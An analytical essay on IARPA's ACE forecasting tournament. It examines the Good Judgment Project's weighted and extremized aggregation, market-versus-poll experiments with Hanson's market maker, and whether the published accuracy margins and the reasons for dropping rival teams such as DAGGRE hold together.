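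Martin (2026) gives a version of the formula in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*. Each person's weight is an accuracy score multiplied by an updating score, both from 0.1 to 1. Suppose three people have recently forecast 80%, 60% and 40%. The first has the top score on both measures and gets a weight of 1. The second has 0.6 for accuracy and 0.5 for updating, which gives a weight of 0.3. The third has 0.4 and 0.5, which gives 0.2. The plain average is 60%, but the weighted average is 71%. Extremizing with a power of 1.5 raises it to 79%.

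The actual settings could be more drastic. For regular teams in the fourth season, the project used only the most recent 20% of forecasts and gave the most accurate person about 16 times the weight of the median person. It chose such settings before each season, using data from earlier seasons, so it could not tune them to the questions that would be scored. Draper did tune its cap on extreme forecasts to the questions on which it was scored.

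Atanasov and colleagues compared the methods on 136 questions from the fourth season. The table gives the Brier scores of the combined forecasts.

| Method | Regular volunteers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Teams, plain average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Teams, full algorithm | 0.203 | 0.156 |
| Market with Hanson's market maker | 0.215 | 0.173 |

The algorithm reduced the error by 11% for regular teams and 6% for superforecasters. Replacing 430 regular team members with 139 superforecasters reduced the error by 27%, even with a plain average. The researchers also drew ten random pairs of superforecaster teams, each with 24 to 28 people, and the plain average of every pair's forecasts beat the full algorithm applied to all the regular teams.

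A rival that copied the algorithm but had different forecasters would have gained only a small part of this advantage. The project needed a large pool of volunteers and at least one season of results to identify the superforecasters.

### Markets against polls

The Good Judgment Project also tested its approach against a market. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), another study led by Atanasov, covered more than 2,400 volunteers and 261 events over two seasons. The project randomly assigned people to an ordinary market, where they traded with one another, or to a prediction poll, where each person stated a probability and received a Brier score. Some people in the polls worked alone and others in teams. The comparison excluded superforecasters, according to Berger (2017) in *Scientists show prediction polls can outdo prediction markets*.

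In both seasons, the market was more accurate than the plain average of the polls. But once the project applied its algorithm to the team polls, they were more accurate than the market, especially early in long questions. This is partly because a market gives more influence to successful traders, who have more money to bet, while a poll needs an algorithm to give better forecasters more influence than a plain average would.

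Market prices can also miss things that traders know. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that combining prices with people's stated beliefs gave better forecasts than prices alone.

The market in the 2017 study had no market maker, the feature Hanson had designed for markets with few traders. The project tested this feature in its third season by randomly assigning 664 people to an ordinary market and 679 to one with Hanson's market maker. Over 147 questions, Hanson's version had an error score of 0.211, 14% lower than the ordinary market's 0.245. The ordinary market did worst relative to Hanson's on questions with fewer than 100 traders, as his theory predicts, though the overall link between relative performance and the number of traders was weak.

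With the market maker, the gap between markets and polls nearly closed. Team polls with the full algorithm have better fourth-season scores in the table, but Atanasov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two systems. Extremizing the superforecasters' market prices by the same amount as their poll forecasts improved the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the polls' 0.156. Most superforecasters with earlier elite experience had chosen which system to join, so the elite comparison is weaker evidence than the third season's randomized comparison.

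These results give no reason to think that Hanson's market maker held DAGGRE back. They cannot show whether letting traders bet on links between questions helped DAGGRE, because the Good Judgment Project's markets priced each question separately. A trader who believed that chemical weapons would bring foreign armies into Syria could not bet on that connection. The project also used different software and recruited its own volunteers. Its third-season market with Hanson's market maker had a median of 74 traders per question, while DAGGRE had about 300 users a month across all its questions. A direct test would randomly assign traders to two markets with the same market maker and questions, and allow conditional bets in only one.

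## The tournament scores and IARPA's decision to fund one team

None of these experiments compared the teams with one another. Only the tournament did, and its Brier scores by team and season are not public. Someone asked for them in the forum thread *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?*, but nobody who replied could supply them. The only public results are a few percentages, most of which come from the winning team.

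### The published margins

The best-known figures are in Tetlock and Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting*, and Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"* reproduces the passage. Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, published other figures on a web page preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The First Championship Season*. That page also quotes Steven Rieber, an IARPA program manager, who put the project's lead over the control group at more than 50%. Goldstein (2016) gave the same figure in *HFC Proposers' Day*, a set of slides for bidders on a later IARPA program.

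| Source | Season | Whose forecast | Compared with | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and Gardner, in Slate Star Codex | First | The project | "Official control group" | 60% |
| Same | Second | The project | "Official control group" | 78% |
| Same | Not stated | The project | University-affiliated rivals | 30% to 70% |
| *Forecasting tournaments* | 2011–2013 | The project's best algorithms | Untrained people working alone, plain average | 60% |
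| Same | 2011–2013 | The project's best algorithms | Other teams | 40% |
| Good Judgment Inc, in Longterm Wiki | Second | Superforecasters' median | Each of the other teams | 35% to 72% |
| *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* | "After two years" | The project | Government benchmark | About 70% |
| Rieber; Goldstein | Not stated | The project | Control group; benchmark methods | More than 50% |

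The government case study in the table adds that the project's improvement was greater than that of the other four teams combined.

The ranges of 30% to 70% and 35% to 72% are close enough that they may describe the same comparison. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two officers of the company, later gave the second range for the project as a whole, but that may not matter much, since the company describes the superforecasters' median as "virtually indistinguishable" from the project's best algorithm. The 40% figure is harder to compare because Tetlock and his co-authors didn't specify whether they meant the best rival or the average one.

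### Two control groups

The 60% figure appears twice in the table, with a different comparison group each time. IARPA's official control group was the government benchmark. But in *Forecasting tournaments*, the control group was people randomly assigned to work alone without training, one of the Good Judgment Project's own experimental conditions. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports that the algorithm beat "a control condition" by as much as 60%.

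The project may have beaten both groups by the same margin, or one account may have the wrong label. If the book's label is wrong, the 60% measures how much the project improved on its own untrained volunteers and is unrelated to IARPA's targets.

### Whether all the figures can be true

Suppose the benchmark scored 0.40 in the second season. A team then needed a Brier score of 0.26 to meet the 35% target. If "35% more accurate" means a 35% lower Brier score, a rival's score is the project's score divided by 0.65. The table calculates scores for the strongest and weakest rivals, using the company's second-season range and treating the superforecasters' median as the project's forecast.

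| Project's improvement on the benchmark | Project's score | Strongest rival | Weakest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.200 | 0.308 (23% better than the benchmark) | 0.714 (79% worse) |
| 70% | 0.120 | 0.185 (54% better) | 0.429 (7% worse) |
| 78% | 0.088 | 0.135 (66% better) | 0.314 (21% better) |

The percentages in brackets do not depend on the benchmark score. With the book's 78%, the strongest rival beat the benchmark by 66%, almost twice what IARPA required. The four rivals' improvements would also total at least 130%, so the project could not have beaten the benchmark by more than all of them combined.

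If the project's improvement was 70%, as the case study reports, the "combined" claim can hold, for instance with rival improvements of 54%, 10%, 5% and −7%. The strongest rival would still have comfortably met the target. All four rivals could have missed it only if the project's improvement was below about 58%. Rieber's "more than 50%" allows for that, but the weakest rival would then have been at least 50% worse than a plain average of the government volunteers' forecasts. A small crowd and an overconfident formula could produce such a remarkably bad result.

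At least one of the figures therefore comes from a different season, comparison group or calculation. The leads over rivals may be differences in percentage points. If the project improved on the benchmark by 70%, rivals 35 to 72 points behind it would range from 35% better than the benchmark to 2% worse, and the best of them would have just met the target. This reading fits the figures fairly well, but none of the sources defines its percentages this way.

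Goldstein's slides contain the only Brier score that IARPA staff attached to the program's methods, about 0.15. He translated it as assigning a 72% probability to events that happen, which fits the tournament's scale, where such a forecast scores 2 × 0.28², or 0.157. If 0.15 was the project's second-season score, the two largest margins imply a surprisingly poor benchmark. A 70% improvement implies a benchmark score of 0.50, which anyone can get on yes/no questions by always answering 50%, and a 78% improvement implies 0.68, which is worse. But Goldstein didn't tie the score to a season, so the project may have scored better than 0.15 in the second.

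According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, the project's best methods were 34.7% more accurate than the intelligence analysts' prediction market on 139 questions in the third season. IARPA had already dropped the other four teams by then, so this comparison was separate from that decision.

### The decision in 2013

In its call for proposals, IARPA planned to compare each team's performance with the second-year target in month 23 of the team's contract. In month 24, it would meet the lead researchers in Washington and tell them whether they would get another year. If the other contracts began around May 2011, as the Applied Research Associates team's did, month 24 was April 2013, when the second season ended.

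The tests of how well users understood each team's displays were also due in month 23. Their results do not appear to be public, but they may have counted for or against a team.

The winners attribute the decision to their lead over the other teams. Tetlock and Gardner wrote that the project was doing so much better than its academic competitors that IARPA dropped those teams, and Good Judgment Inc gives the same reason. Warren Hatch, the company's president and chief executive, was more specific on the podcast Manifold. He recalled that some rivals met the government's goal or came close in the first year, but that none was meeting it by the second. The government then decided, he said, to "consolidate resources" in the Good Judgment team.

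Of these accounts, only Hatch's connects the decision to the target. He gave it roughly seven years later, as head of a company that uses this victory to sell forecasting services. He didn't give any team's score or say how much of the rivals' money went to the project.

The government case study does not give a reason for the decision, but it supports part of what Hatch said. If the other four teams' improvements added up to less than about 70%, they averaged less than about 18%, roughly half the 35% IARPA required. At most one of them can have reached 35%, unless others did worse than the benchmark, so at least three probably missed the target. The case study is a less self-interested source than Hatch, although program staff also had reason to present ACE as a success.

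It is uncertain whether the strongest rival also missed its target. This may not have mattered, because IARPA was free to drop a team that had met its target. The claim that IARPA dropped the four teams because they missed their targets rests on Hatch's recollection.

### What the teams did next

George Mason's team, DAGGRE, lost its place in the tournament but kept IARPA as its sponsor. *Sign up for DAGGRE to improve science & technology forecasting*, a post by the AI research institute MIRI, quotes the team's May 2013 announcement that it would move from geopolitics to science and technology. The move was meant "to better use its combinatorial capabilities", meaning its system of bets on linked events. The quoted passage does not mention a lost contract.

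The work moved to ForeST, a separate IARPA program. IARPA's poster *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* gives the program's dates as June 2013 to June 2015, so it began almost as soon as DAGGRE's geopolitical market closed. The poster lists combinatorial prediction markets among the innovations the agency wanted and names George Mason as one of three prime contractors. IARPA therefore kept funding this technology after it stopped paying for it as a tournament entry, and made it the centerpiece of ForeST.

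SciCast replaced DAGGRE in January 2014, Robin Hanson wrote that month in *Announcing*, a post on Overcoming Bias. The team had rebuilt the market from scratch to handle ten times as many users and questions. A thousand people had registered in advance, and the goal on IARPA's poster was about 10,000 experts and 1,000 events a year. SciCast closed in June 2015 after losing its main IARPA funding.

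The Applied Research Associates, Draper and Jacobs projects have no known comparable successor. Their researchers kept publishing analyses of the forecasts they had collected, and some began to work with the winners. By 2014 Eva Chen, who developed the contribution method with Budescu, had moved to the University of Pennsylvania and co-written *Forecasting tournaments*. Ed Merkle, who had worked with the UC Irvine group, co-wrote *The psychology of intelligence analysis* a year later. Christopher Karvetski, from the George Mason side, had published with Charles Twardy on forecasters whose probabilities for all possible answers don't add up to 100%. He later wrote *Superforecasters* (Karvetski 2021), a technical paper for Good Judgment Inc that compares its forecasters with the public.

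*Forecasting tournaments*, by Tetlock and his co-authors, acknowledges the other teams' research and warns against assuming that the winner of such a contest contributes most to science. It credits Steyvers, Merkle and colleagues, for example, with proposing to judge forecasters by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a forecaster gave a higher number to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Someone who gives 40% to every event that happens and 30% to every other event gets a perfect result, although the Brier score would penalize both numbers. The area under the curve measures only how well a forecaster tells the two kinds of event apart, whereas the tournament also rewarded putting the right number on them.

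The Good Judgment Project used its two extra seasons to repeat its experiments and try new ones, including the markets that used Hanson's market maker. It still had to compete against the benchmark. According to Luckbox, a radio interview with one superforecaster brought in 20,000 volunteers for the fourth season, of whom about 5,000 remained at the end. Medical Xpress (2015) reported in January that the group was still sending forecasts to the intelligence community for scoring.

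### Recruiting and retention

The case study reports that four of the five teams struggled to recruit and keep enough people, because forecasting took about an hour a week. The exception was the Good Judgment Project, where many volunteers spent dozens of hours a week on it. "We recruited more people than the other teams," Mellers told Luckbox, adding that her team had better access to people who could find volunteers.

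The project differed from its rivals more clearly in how many questions each volunteer answered than in how many volunteers it had or how educated they were. Mellers and colleagues found that its volunteers answered an average of 48 questions in the first season and 65 in the second. In the Applied Research Associates data, the average was about ten. Draper recruited slightly more people in all than the project had at the start of the second season, and they were about as well educated as the project's volunteers, 64% of whom had some postgraduate training.

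Only 7% of the project's volunteers dropped out in the first season and 3% in the second. This may be partly because volunteers had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests before joining, so people likely to lose interest may well have done so before the project counted them. The project also paid a flat amount to volunteers who gave a minimum number of answers, which gave casual volunteers a reason to continue.

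*Forecasting tournaments* attributes "roughly 10% of the advantage" over other teams' forecasters to recruitment and retention. Literally, that is a tenth of the lead, but the next items in the list are improvements of about 10% in accuracy, so this figure may be one too. The paper doesn't explain how it was measured. Under either reading, the figure probably leaves out an indirect benefit, a larger supply of superforecasters. A team with 300 active forecasters has only six people in its top 2%, enough for half of one superforecaster team.

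The tournament could not separate these effects from the quality of a team's formula. IARPA changed the design for its next forecasting program, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which combined human and machine forecasts. Goldstein's slides describe a randomised trial in which the government would supply one pool of forecasters to test every team's methods.

### Methods and money

The Slate Star Codex blogger wondered what the other teams had been doing and passed on a suggestion that they had tried "more straightforward wisdom of crowds" methods. This description understates the sophistication of their mathematics but is more accurate about where they put their effort. The three survey teams published mainly on how to combine forecasts, and George Mason's technical work went largely into computing.

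According to the case study, every team had to choose whether to spend on better ways to collect judgments, better ways to combine them, or training. The winner made progress on all three. Hatch likewise recalled that other teams had backed particular ideas, while his "tried them all". A team that randomly assigns volunteers to several methods can discard the failures after a season more easily than one that has built its whole system around a single idea.

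Each of the project's advantages may have been small. *Forecasting tournaments* credits training with an improvement of about 10%, teams and markets with another 10%, and the algorithm with 35% over a plain average. But rivals also had algorithms, and the best one from Applied Research Associates cut the error of that team's own average by 28%. That left 72% of the error, compared with 65% for the project, so on those figures the project's algorithm left only about 10% less error than its rival's. If recruitment added another 10%, the four advantages together would leave 0.9⁴ = 0.66 of the error. That is a lead of 34%, near the bottom of the published range, before adding any benefit from superforecasters. The calculation is rough, because the percentages come from different questions and gains by individuals shrink when a team averages their forecasts, but it shows that the project could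 have won by a wide margin without a much better algorithm.

We don't know whether the Good Judgment Project also had more money than the other teams. George Mason announced the value of its contract, but the other four teams have no comparable public figures, so nobody can compare the teams' accuracy per dollar.

### The contest rules

The rules gave George Mason's specialty little chance to earn points. IARPA planned only unconditional questions for the first season and specified in its call that in later seasons "the number of conditions will not require combinatorial methods". The conditional questions that Mellers and colleagues describe had two possible conditions and two outcomes. A survey team could handle one without a network of linked prices by asking for two probabilities, such as the chance of sanctions if a country defaults and the chance if it doesn't.

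DAGGRE could still have benefited on ordinary questions, because a trade on one event could correct the price of a related event that nobody was watching. But the evaluator scored only the probabilities for those questions, not the thousands of other combinations the market could price. The team's stated reason for moving to science and technology fits this explanation, though a team that had just lost its place would have had reason to say that anyway.

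The other three teams collected probabilities by survey, as the winner mostly did, and the questions suited their methods just as well, so the same rule can't explain why they lost.
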